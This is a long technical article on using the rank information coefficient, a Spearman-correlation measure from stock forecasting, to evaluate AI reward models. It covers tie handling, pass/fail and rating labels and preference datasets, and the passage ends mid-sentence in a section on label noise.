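# The Rank Information Coefficient as a Measure of Reward Model Quality

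## What reward models and the rank information coefficient are

The rank information coefficient, or rank IC, is a score for forecasters in quantitative investing, which uses statistical models to pick stocks. It measures how closely a forecaster's ranking of many stocks matches the ranking of their later returns. A reward model, which is used to train AI language models, takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. People mostly use both forecasts and reward model scores to rank things, and they eventually compare those rankings with a record of what was better. Rank IC might therefore also be able to grade a reward model, with responses in place of stocks and human judgements in place of returns.

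### Reward models

Training a language model to write better answers requires a way to grade them. A program can check arithmetic, but a person has to judge a summary or a piece of advice, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every response that a training run produces. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual solution. Developers ask people to compare a limited number of responses, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and use that model to grade responses from then on.

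That second model is the reward model. It is normally a language model adapted to output a number. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a benchmark of the same name, describes the number as proportional to the quality of the text, or to some aspects of it. The qualification is fair, since the model can learn only what was preferred in the comparisons.

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a label marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The label usually comes from a person, though an automatic check or another language model can supply it. To turn such choices into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward model $r$, the probability that a judge prefers the first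 response is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labels that people really gave as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

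A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response scores three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores three points below. Ranking a pair wrongly by a wide margin adds far more to the loss than ranking it wrongly by a narrow one.

Both formulas depend only on the gap between two scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to one prompt does not affect training, but it becomes a problem when someone compares scores across prompts. The scores also have no fixed unit that an evaluator could check them against, which makes a measure based on their order a natural candidate for grading reward models.

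Reward models have three main uses. The simplest is best-of-n selection, in which a language model drafts n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, and specifically which response ranks first.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to change the language model itself. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, developers first fine-tune the language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human comparisons, then run proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO shifts the language model toward responses that score well, in steps small enough to keep it close to the version that wrote them. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the updated model's responses, refine the reward model with them, and repeat the process.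 In RLHF, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark tests this with prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, so they cannot show whether a reward model meets the second condition.

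The remaining use is data filtering, in which a developer scores a large set of candidate training examples and keeps the higher-scoring ones. Those examples usually answer different prompts, so filtering relies on comparisons that a reward model trained on preference pairs was never directly trained to make.

### The information coefficient in investing

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation, the ordinary version, uses the values themselves. Spearman's replaces each value with its rank, meaning its position when the values are sorted, and then takes Pearson's correlation of the two sets of ranks. Suppose five responses have scores of 9.1, 2.0, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4. Their ranks are one to five, and they would still be one to five if the top score were 900. QuantRocket's *Spearman Rank Correlation*, a lecture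 for people who build trading models, describes the measure as robust to outliers and to the scale of the data.

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between predicted returns and the returns that followed. Satchell and Williams (2010), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Forecasting Skill in Financial Markets*, trace it to a 1973 model of active management by Treynor and Black, who used the quantity but didn't call it that. The name caught on within a decade, and Coggin and Hunter (1983), in *Problems in Measuring the Quality of Investment Information*, reported that many investment firms used the coefficient to assess analysts and valuation models.

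The rank IC is the same measure computed with Spearman's correlation. At the start of a month, a model scores every stock in a chosen set. At the end of the month, the investor ranks the stocks once by score and once by return, then correlates the two rankings to get one number for that month. Lin, Su and Yang (2026), in *LambdaRankIC*, define the measure as this monthly correlation averaged over time. It is clearer to call the value for one period the "rank IC" and the average the "mean rank IC". Usage in finance is loose in other ways too. Numerai, a hedge fund that collects stock forecasts from the public, defines plain "IC" as a Spearman correlation in its notice *Information Coefficient (IC) added to Signals*. Investors also value steady forecasting, so they often divide the mean rank IC by the rank IC's standard deviation across periods. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends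 this ratio, known as the ICIR, as an estimate of a strategy's return per unit of risk.

The rank information coefficient uses ranks rather than the predicted returns themselves, mainly because the predictions are inaccurate but still useful for ordering stocks. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best machine-learning models explained around 0.5% of the variation in monthly returns. A common strategy sorts stocks by score, buys the top tenth and sells the bottom tenth short. This can work if the winners rank above the losers, even when the forecasts are badly wrong about how much each stock will gain.

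The other reason for using ranks is robustness to outliers, though the evidence for it is weaker than commonly claimed. Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020), in *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, tried both correlations and found practically identical results for their purposes. But they drew their simulated returns from a normal distribution, where extreme values are rare, so their result is only weak evidence against the rank version.

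A higher rank IC also does not guarantee a better portfolio. When Lin and colleagues compared six methods on US stocks, a model that learned from pairwise comparisons had a mean rank IC of 0.083, compared with 0.047 for plain linear regression. But the regression portfolio had the better Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility), at 0.74 compared with 0.57. The method that optimised rank IC directly had the highest rank IC and the best Sharpe ratio.

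### Why 0.05 counts as good

ICs are typically small. In the CFA Institute Research Foundation's *The Future of Investment Management* (2018), an average forecaster has an IC of zero, a good one 0.05 and a great one 0.10. Zhang and colleagues say that a stellar model may have an IC of only 0.05 or 0.1. The single-factor signals they tabulate, such as a company's earnings relative to its share price, average between about 0.01 and 0.04.

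An IC of 0.05 is a very slight edge. If returns and forecast errors are normally distributed, the forecaster gets the direction right for roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{IC}/\pi$ of stocks, or 51.6%. Great forecasters reach 53.2%.

Repetition makes such an edge valuable. The CFA Institute Research Foundation book illustrates this with a roulette wheel. The casino wins an even-money bet 20 times in 38, which gives an IC of about 0.05. If the players staked their whole year's money on one spin, the casino would have a 47% chance of losing that amount. If they spread the money equally over 100,000 spins, the casino's average return would be 5.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.32%.

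The investor's counterpart is a rule called the fundamental law of active management:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \mathrm{IC} \times \sqrt{\mathrm{BR}} \times \mathrm{TC}.$$

IR is the information ratio, the return that the manager's own choices add divided by the risk they add. BR, the breadth, is the number of independent bets a year, and TC, the transfer coefficient, measures how fully the portfolio follows the forecasts. A stock picker with an IC of 0.05, 2,000 bets a year and a transfer coefficient of 0.35 gets an information ratio of 0.78, well above the threshold of about 0.5 for the top quarter of managers. Someone who times the whole market with an IC of 0.10, but makes only four bets a year with a transfer coefficient of 0.6, gets 0.12.

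### From stocks to responses

The translation to reward models is easy to write down.

| Investing | Reward model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Period (one month's cross-section of stocks) | Batch (the set of responses behind one correlation) |
| Stock | Response |
| Predicted return | Reward score |
| Realised return | Preference label |

A preference label here means any human judgement of responses, whether a choice between two, a rating, a ranking or a pass/fail mark. The rank IC of a batch of responses is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's scores and the preference labels for those responses. The mean rank IC is the average over many batches.

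A rank IC that is good for an investor is too low for a reward model. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a reward model with a rank IC of 0.05 would put a random pair of responses in the right order about 52% of the time. An investor can pool thousands of bets that weak, but a user who receives a single response from best-of-n selection gains almost nothing. Reward models should also reach far higher values, since they don't face rival traders who have already competed away whatever is easy to predict. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which compared automatic judges of robot videos with human experts, treats a Spearman correlation above 0.5 as strongly positive, which is ten times the value considered good for a stock picker.

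Labels differ from returns in two ways. First, a return is an observed outcome, the same for everyone who looks it up, whereas a label is a judgement on which careful people may differ. Malik and colleagues cite this subjectivity in explaining why they preferred tasks with right and wrong answers, such as an instruction to avoid the letter "u", which a short program can check. The second difference favours labels, because scoring a response does not change the label a person has already given it. Satchell and Williams show that, by contrast, an investor whose trades move the price pushes it toward the forecast, which reduces the return that would have shown the investor's skill. In the extreme case of a perfect forecaster, the measured IC falls to zero.

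The comparison with investing is also strained when it comes to batches. An investor's periods follow the calendar, so a plot of monthly rank ICs can reveal a signal that is fading. Batches have no such order, and the evaluator decides what goes into them. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues narrowed roughly 3,000 promising prompts to 1,865, gathered responses from 20 models and from human writers, and for most prompts set one acceptable response against three flawed ones. These decisions are sensible for a benchmark, but other sensible decisions would have given the same reward model a different figure.

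### How far the measure is in use

The rank IC is a standard measure in finance, but no published work appears to use the name for reward models. Evaluators have already done the same calculation by averaging per-prompt Spearman correlations. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also lists Spearman's coefficient among the metrics for test sets with several responses to each prompt.

Other work on reward models also uses Spearman correlations, but often to compare different rankings. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) correlates a reward model's ranking of candidate answers with its own ranking after a change to the input, which tests stability and involves no human labels. Deleting the question entirely disturbed the ranking less than any other change tested, so a high correlation of this kind can even be a bad sign.

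*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compares a reward model's ranking of 20 language models, based on the quality of their responses, with an independent ranking from human votes. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the same benchmark, suggests that accuracy may suit the ranking of individual responses and Spearman correlation the ranking of models. The benchmark did not compute this Spearman correlation over individual responses, so the suggestion is not an argument against the rank IC.

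The usual benchmark score is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it formally, counting a tie as half a point, and cites five earlier works that use it. Newer benchmarks often add a stricter variant. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise accuracy and the share of prompts on which the preferred response scores higher than all three alternatives. *RewardBench 2* uses this one-in-four format for most of its score, which lowers the score from random guessing from 50% to 25%.

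Pairwise accuracy and the rank IC are closely related, since both depend only on which pairs of responses the reward model misorders. Accuracy weights every misordered pair equally, while the rank IC, as a Spearman correlation, gives more weight to pairs that are far apart in the human ranking. Placing the worst response of a batch above the best therefore lowers the rank IC more than swapping two neighbours does.

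## Computing the coefficient for one batch

To compute the rank IC of a batch, an evaluator ranks the responses by score, ranks them again by label, and correlates the two rankings. Rank 1 can mean best or worst, but it has to mean the same thing in both rankings, or the coefficient's sign flips.

Write $a_i$ for the rank of response $i$ by score, $b_i$ for its rank by label, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the average ranks. Then

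$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

If no scores tie and no labels tie, each ranking contains the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ exactly once. Every such ranking has the same average, $(n+1)/2$, and the same variance, $(n^2-1)/12$. Only the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$ can then vary, and the formula shrinks to a shortcut that many textbooks print:

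$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

### An example with five responses

Suppose a person ranks five responses from A (best) to E (worst), and a reward model scores them as follows.

| Response | Score | Rank by score | Rank by label | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
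| E | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank IC is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

If a reward model gives B, C and D the same ranks as the person did but swaps A and E, the squared differences for A and E are each 16, and the rank IC is $1 - 192/120 = -0.6$. The coefficient is well below zero even though three of the five responses are in the right place.

Kendall's tau, the other common rank correlation, is computed from pairs of responses, so a batch of five responses gives ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the scores and the labels put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs that are concordant, so without ties tau equals twice the accuracy minus one.

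| | Discordant pairs | Rank IC | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours swapped (A with B, D with E) | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Best and worst swapped (A with E) | 7 of 10 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The rank IC is higher than tau in the top row and lower in the bottom one.

### What a swap costs

Lin and colleagues derive the exact price of a single mistake. Without ties, the only part of $\rho$ that depends on the reward model is the sum of products $\sum_i a_i b_i$. Let responses $i$ and $j$ trade places in the model's ranking. Every other term stays as it was, and the sum changes by

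$$(a_j b_i + a_i b_j) - (a_i b_i + a_j b_j) = (a_j - a_i)(b_i - b_j).$$

Multiplying by the constant that turns this sum into a correlation gives the size of the change:

$$|\Delta\rho| = \frac{12\,|a_i - a_j|\,|b_i - b_j|}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With five responses, the constant is 12/120, or 0.1. In a perfect ranking, swapping two neighbours therefore lowers the coefficient by 0.1, and swapping the best and worst responses lowers it by $0.1 \times 4 \times 4 = 1.6$, from 1 to −0.6, as above.

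Swapping two items $k$ places apart lowers the rank IC in proportion to $k^2$, but lowers tau only roughly in proportion to $k$. The swap creates $2k-1$ discordant pairs, and in a batch of five each of those lowers tau by 0.2.

| Places apart | Fall in rank IC | Fall in Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Lin and colleagues also explain the extra weight. One minus the rank IC equals the same constant times a sum over the discordant pairs, with each pair weighted by the difference between its members' true ranks. Swapping A and E creates seven discordant pairs, with differences of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. These add up to 16, whereas tau would count each pair once, for a total of seven.

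This weighting probably suits human labels, because people often disagree about which of two similar responses is better. A reward model that reverses two neighbouring responses may only reflect that kind of disagreement, but reversing the best and worst responses is much more likely to be a mistake.

The formula does not account for where in the ranking a mistake happens. Swapping the top two responses lowers the coefficient by 0.1, and so does swapping the bottom two. Tau and pairwise accuracy have the same property. Search engines instead use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which divides the value of each result by a factor that grows further down the list. In a list of five, that factor alone makes a swap of the top two count about eight times as much as a swap of the bottom two. Treating all positions equally looks like a weakness for best-of-n selection, which shows the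 user only the top response.

### Training on the coefficient

Lin and colleagues derived the swap formula to train stock-picking models directly on the rank IC. They needed it because training nudges a model in whatever direction improves its objective, but a tiny change in one score almost never changes the order, so the rank IC stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction is better.

Their method, LambdaRankIC, borrows a workaround from search engines called LambdaRank. It runs in a loop:

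1. The algorithm takes pairs of stocks from the same month and turns each gap in score into a probability that the better stock ranks higher. This is the logistic formula that reward model developers take from Bradley and Terry.
2. It pushes the two scores apart, harder when that probability is low.
3. It multiplies each push by the change in rank IC that swapping the two stocks would cause.
4. It adds up the pushes on each stock, fits a small decision tree to the totals, updates the scores with a fraction of the tree's output, and ranks the stocks again.

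If step 3 gave every pair a weight of one, the loss would be the ordinary pairwise loss used to train reward models. LambdaRankIC is thus a reweighted preference loss, and in principle a developer could apply the same weights to human rankings of several responses. The weights would make no difference for the usual preference data, which has two responses per prompt, because every pair would have the same weight.

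Lin and colleagues also prove that their loss is at least one minus the rank IC, so a loss of zero would mean a rank IC of one. This guarantee is weak, so support for the method has to come from the experiments. The proof replaces a factor of 1 with the gap in predicted rank, which averages 167 places between two random stocks in a month with 500 of them.

In the simplest simulation, each stock's return was an exact linear function of ten features, with no noise. Lin and colleagues trained on 80 months of 500 stocks and tested on 40 more. The test rank IC rose from 0.772 after one round to 0.949 after 1,000. They then used 100 features, added noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution has, and compared three objectives on the same kind of model. These are the highest test rank ICs at any point in training:

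| Signal variance ÷ noise variance | LambdaRankIC | Squared-error regression | NDCG objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Plain regression, which doesn't use ranks, produced a better ranking than LambdaRankIC in two of the three settings. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 1,000 rounds. That may explain the top row, where LambdaRankIC was still improving at round 999, but in the middle row it peaked at round 665, so more training would probably not have helped. In the third setting, where noise was much stronger than the signal, regression peaked after 38 rounds and then overfitted, and LambdaRankIC produced the better ranking.

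Stock returns resemble the noisy case. In the comparison of six methods on US stocks, which covered 1964 to 2024 and 94 characteristics per company, LambdaRankIC reached a mean rank IC of 0.115, against 0.086 for the NDCG objective and 0.042 to 0.047 for three kinds of regression. Its ICIR was 1.03, and the next-best method's was 0.81. The portfolio built from its top and bottom tenths earned 2.22% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 0.92. The next-best Sharpe ratio, 0.83, came from a neural network regression with a mean rank IC of 0.043. LambdaRankIC's portfolio also had a maximum drawdown of 64%, compared with 44% for linear regression.

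The breakdown by tenths is more relevant to reward models. Most of LambdaRankIC's advantage came from the bottom of its ranking, where the worst tenth of stocks lost 1.20% a month. Its top tenth earned 1.01%, less than the top tenth of any of the three regressions (1.17% to 1.37%). An investor can profit from both ends of the ranking by selling the worst stocks short, but best-of-n selection uses only the top-ranked response, so identifying the worst responses accurately doesn't improve it. Reward models also have higher rank ICs, which puts them closer to the simulated settings where regression won, so the market results may well not carry over.

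### What the ranks leave out

The rank IC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them, adding ten to all of them or exponentiating them doesn't change it. Two reward models with different scales can therefore be compared without adjustment. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores also has no effect, provided that all responses in the batch answer the same prompt.

Ranking also discards useful information about the size of the gaps between scores. If two reward models rank a batch identically, their rank ICs are equal, even if neighbouring scores differ by 0.01 in one model and by 3 in the other. The first model's scores imply almost even odds that the higher-scored neighbour is preferred, while the second's imply near certainty.

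Clipping rewards at fixed upper and lower limits gives every response beyond a limit the same score. This removes the order among those responses, so clipping is not a harmless rescaling. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward models that favour long answers, describes this common practice in training.

Pearson's correlation on the raw values reflects the size of the gaps between them, but one outlier can distort it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to grade automatic scorers of machine translation, gives the example of a noisy but roughly linear scorer. Adding one extreme point at (100, 100) raises its Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82. The paper recommends computing both kinds of correlation when linear agreement and correct ordering both matter.

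### Ties and undefined batches

Tied items share the average of the places they occupy. If two responses tie for third and fourth, both get rank 3.5. The general formula still works, but the shortcut doesn't, because tied ranks vary less than the numbers 1 to $n$.

The shortcut's error is small with one tie. In an example from the documentation of SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, the correlation between 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 6, 7, 8, 7 is 0.821, and the shortcut would give 0.825. More ties make the error worse, and pass/fail labels are a common source of ties because they allow only two distinct ranks. *Large-scale correlations between QSOs and IRAS galaxies*, an astronomy paper that ranks patches of sky by their number of galaxies, shows that the shortcut gives exactly 0.5 for a batch of any size when every item on one side ties. A reward model could therefore get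 a respectable 0.5 by giving every response the same score. The error comes from the shortcut, although the paper attributes it to average ranks and recommends ranking tied items at random. Using the shortcut on tied data is an easy mistake to make in this field, since *ODIN* gives it as the definition of Spearman's correlation without mentioning ties.

If all the scores in a batch are equal, or all the labels are, one of the sums under the square root is zero and the general formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. SciPy then issues a warning and returns "nan", for "not a number". Deutsch and colleagues point out that substituting zero penalises a scorer for predicting ties even where the human scores tie too. Leaving undefined batches out also affects the average across batches.

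Tied items may be equal, or they may have a true order that the measurement was too coarse to detect. Corsi and Urbano (2024) make this distinction in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, a paper on comparing search results. Statisticians have usually assumed that a true order exists. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) makes a similar distinction and notes that, if the true order exists but is unknown, one can only report the set of correlations that the possible orders would produce.

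The choice can reverse a comparison between two scorers. Deutsch and colleagues give an example of six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces the four-way tie but reverses the last two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it correctly orders every pair that the humans scored differently but also separates the four translations they tied. The Kendall and accuracy figures below are from Deutsch and colleagues, and the Spearman figures are calculated from the same scores.

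| Measure | Reproduces the tie, reverses one pair | Splits the tie, reverses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Spearman, average ranks | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Spearman, mean over random tie-breaks | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Tau-a divides by all pairs, tied or not, so it can't reach 1 when there are ties. Tau-b, SciPy's default, shrinks the divisor to compensate:

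$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}},$$

where $C$ and $D$ count concordant and discordant pairs, $T_h$ counts pairs that tie only in the human labels, and $T_m$ counts pairs that tie only in the model's scores. The accuracy in the last row treats a tie as a prediction like any other, right if the humans also had a tie and wrong otherwise. If the four tied translations do have a hidden order, the scorer that splits them might be perfect or might have them backwards. Its true Spearman correlation then lies anywhere from 0.43 to 1, and 0.71 is the average over all possible orders.

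Spearman's correlation with average ranks corresponds to tau-b, and both can be higher when a reward model gives responses tied *scores* than when it orders them at random. For example, a reward model might separate A and B from the worse responses C, D and E, but be unable to distinguish the responses within each group. If it orders each group at random, its rank IC averages 0.75. If it gives each group a single score, its rank IC is 0.87, an increase of 0.12 that comes only from using coarser scores. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a paper on comparing models of the brain with measured activity, proposes using the average over random tie-breaks instead for models that predict ties. A simple formula gives this average without simulation. Corsi and Urbano likewise assign this kind of measure to cases where one ranking serves as the reference, as the human labels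 do here.

How ties are handled matters less for an ordinary reward model, because its scores are decimal numbers that rarely coincide. When only the labels tie, the two versions of Spearman's correlation differ by a factor that depends on the labels alone, so both rank any set of reward models in the same order on a given batch. But the factor changes from batch to batch, so the two versions could still rank the models differently when the coefficients are averaged across batches. A language model that grades responses from 1 to 10 produces many ties, so the rule for handling them needs to be stated.

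Breaking ties by position in the file is the one option to avoid, because when the scores and the labels both tie, the same file order settles both ties and creates false agreement. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document ID inflated the similarity of search results in this way. Lin and colleagues also break ties by file position, but this is harmless for stock returns, which almost never tie.

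In translation research, the rule for handling ties can greatly change how scorers rank. The field's annual evaluation used four versions of Kendall's tau between 2010 and 2022. Deutsch and colleagues re-evaluated 18 scorers of English–German translation, including a dummy that always predicts a tie. A method that asks GPT-4 for a score ranked first under tau-b and fifteenth under an older version that counts every tied score as an error. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights, went from second to sixteenth, although batches where tau-b is undefined explain part of its high rank under tau-b.

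The paper proposes its own accuracy measure, which gives credit for ties. Since most scorers almost never produce an exact tie, it adds a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is chosen separately for each scorer to give its best result on the test data. With this step, the GPT-4 method came sixth and MaTESe fourth. I find the argument for crediting ties convincing when the human ties are trustworthy, as when expert translators found no errors in either text. But the resulting numbers are hard to interpret, because the dummy scored 0.534 when about 53% of the human pairs tied, and the best real scorer reached only 0.605.

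Tie calibration also doesn't work with the rank IC. With a threshold slightly above 1, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not, and no set of ranks can represent that. To count near-ties as ties, an evaluator would have to round the scores into bands first, and then deal with the unearned 0.12 gain that coarse scores produced in the five-response example.

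## Human preference labels in place of realised returns

Each stock's return over a month is a single decimal number, so an investor can rank stocks by outcome without making a judgement. Human labels are coarser. They usually record a preference between two responses, a pass/fail mark, or a rating on a short scale, and the same reward model can have quite different rank ICs depending on which type of label is used.

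### Choices between two responses

If a batch is a single pair, both rankings contain only the numbers 1 and 2. The rank IC is then +1 when the reward model scores the preferred response higher and −1 when it doesn't. Averaging over many pairs gives the share of hits minus the share of misses:

$$\text{mean rank IC} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

An accuracy of 75% gives a mean coefficient of 0.5, and random guessing gives 0. A tied score leaves the coefficient undefined, but replacing it with zero has the same effect as the half point that pairwise accuracy usually gives for a tie. The ICIR also follows from the accuracy, because when every coefficient is +1 or −1 and their mean is $\mu$, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\mu^2}$.

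For most preference data, the rank IC is pairwise accuracy on another scale. This includes large recent collections such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has 40,476 pairs. The rank IC measures something different only when a batch has at least three responses with comparable labels.

### Pass/fail marks

A pass/fail mark records whether a response is acceptable, for example whether code passes its tests. The usual measure for such data is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ responses pass and that no scores tie. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUC as the probability that a random passing response outscores a random failing one, so AUC is the pairwise accuracy over all $m(n-m)$ pairs of one passing and one failing response.

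To get from AUC to the rank IC, count ranks upward from the lowest score. A perfect scorer puts the passing responses in the top $m$ places, and their average rank is then $n/2$ higher than that of the failing responses. In general the gap is $\tfrac{n}{2}(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)$. The labels have only two distinct average ranks, also $n/2$ apart, and *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, works out the sum of their squared deviations as $nm(n-m)/4$. The untied scores have a sum of $n(n^2-1)/12$. Putting these into the general formula gives

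$$\rho = \frac{(2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)\,\dfrac{nm(n-m)}{4}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{nm(n-m)}{4}\cdot\dfrac{n(n^2-1)}{12}}} = (2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)\sqrt{\frac{3m(n-m)}{n^2-1}}.$$

With $n=2$ and $m=1$ the square root is 1, which brings back the result for pairs. In larger batches it is below 1, so even a perfect scorer can't reach 1. These are the values for 16 responses:

| Passing responses | Rank IC of a perfect scorer | Rank IC at an AUC of 0.9 |
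|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The maximum coefficient is low because the reward model ranks all 16 responses, while the labels only separate passes from failures. Averaging over random tie-breaks lowers the maximum further, to its square. A perfect scorer then gets 0.75 with eight passes and 0.18 with one.

This makes a mean over prompts of varying difficulty hard to interpret. A prompt that half the responses solve has about twice the weight of a prompt that only one response solves, and a prompt that all or none of them solve has no defined coefficient. Dividing each coefficient by its ceiling removes the unequal weights but gives $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$, so it seems simpler to report the mean AUC.

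The problem disappears if every batch has the same number of correct and incorrect responses. Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so the ceiling on these prompts is always 0.77 and the only other possible values are 0.26, −0.26 and −0.77.

### Ratings and full rankings

Ratings are a cheap way to label a large batch, because 16 responses need only 16 ratings. Comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements, which is 6 for four responses and 120 for 16. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use memories of their users, participants earned $14 an hour for a half-hour task with up to 15 comparisons. That is about 47 cents per comparison for 15 comparisons, although the task also included other steps. At that rate, paying one person to judge all 120 pairs would cost $56.

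The drawback of ratings is that they can tie. Four independent ratings on a five-point scale include a tie at least 81% of the time, and more often if raters favour some levels. Ties lower the ceiling again, though usually by less than with pass/fail marks. If 16 responses are spread almost evenly over the five levels, a reward model that orders every untied pair correctly gets a rank IC of 0.98. If 12 of them get a 4 and the others are split between 3 and 5, it gets 0.76.

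People can also rank a whole batch directly, at least when it is small. In a human evaluation in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), 12 volunteers ranked three responses to each prompt by helpfulness. Ranking 16 long answers in one sitting would be much harder.

An evaluator can also rank responses from pairwise votes with the Bradley–Terry model, giving each response its own strength instead of a reward model's score. The evaluator finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then sorts the responses by strength.

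Suppose A wins three of its four comparisons with B, B wins three of four with C, and nobody compares A with C. The fit gives A odds of 3 to 1 over B and B odds of 3 to 1 over C, so A has odds of 9 to 1 over C, or a 90% chance of winning. If judges compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks the responses by their number of wins, so the evaluator can count wins instead. The fit is most useful when judges have seen only some of the pairs. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), for example, arranged six answers to each prompt in a circle and asked people to compare only neighbours. This took six comparisons per prompt instead of 15 and still linked all six answers.

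The fit also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the fit gives all three the same strength, which hides those preferences.

### Datasets with several rated responses

Three well-known datasets have ratings of more than one response per prompt.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Rated responses | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
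| HelpSteer | 4 | 37,120 | About 200 people, one per response |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 21,362 | About 1,000 people, at least three per response |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 255,864 | GPT-4 |

Only HelpSteer has human ratings of more than two responses to a prompt. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, without comparing it to the others. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has more raters but limits each same-prompt batch to two responses to lighten the raters' mental load. That limit made the ratings more reliable.

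In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew responses from a pool of 17 language models and had GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A rank IC on these data therefore measures agreement with GPT-4. To see how far GPT-4 agreed with people, they asked three students to judge 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more than the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Random answers would agree 33% of the time.

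Their experiments also suggest that raters should see a whole batch of responses together. Reward models trained on scores that GPT-4 gave to all four responses at once predicted human choices on one unfamiliar dataset with about 65% accuracy, compared with 62% when GPT-4 scored one response at a time. This is only weak evidence, because the joint scores also differed in covering four separate qualities.

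### What label noise does to the coefficient

Raters make mistakes, and mistakes pull the rank IC toward zero. Statisticians describe the size of the problem with reliability, the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between responses. The correlation between two raters' labels is an estimate of it. If the errors are random,

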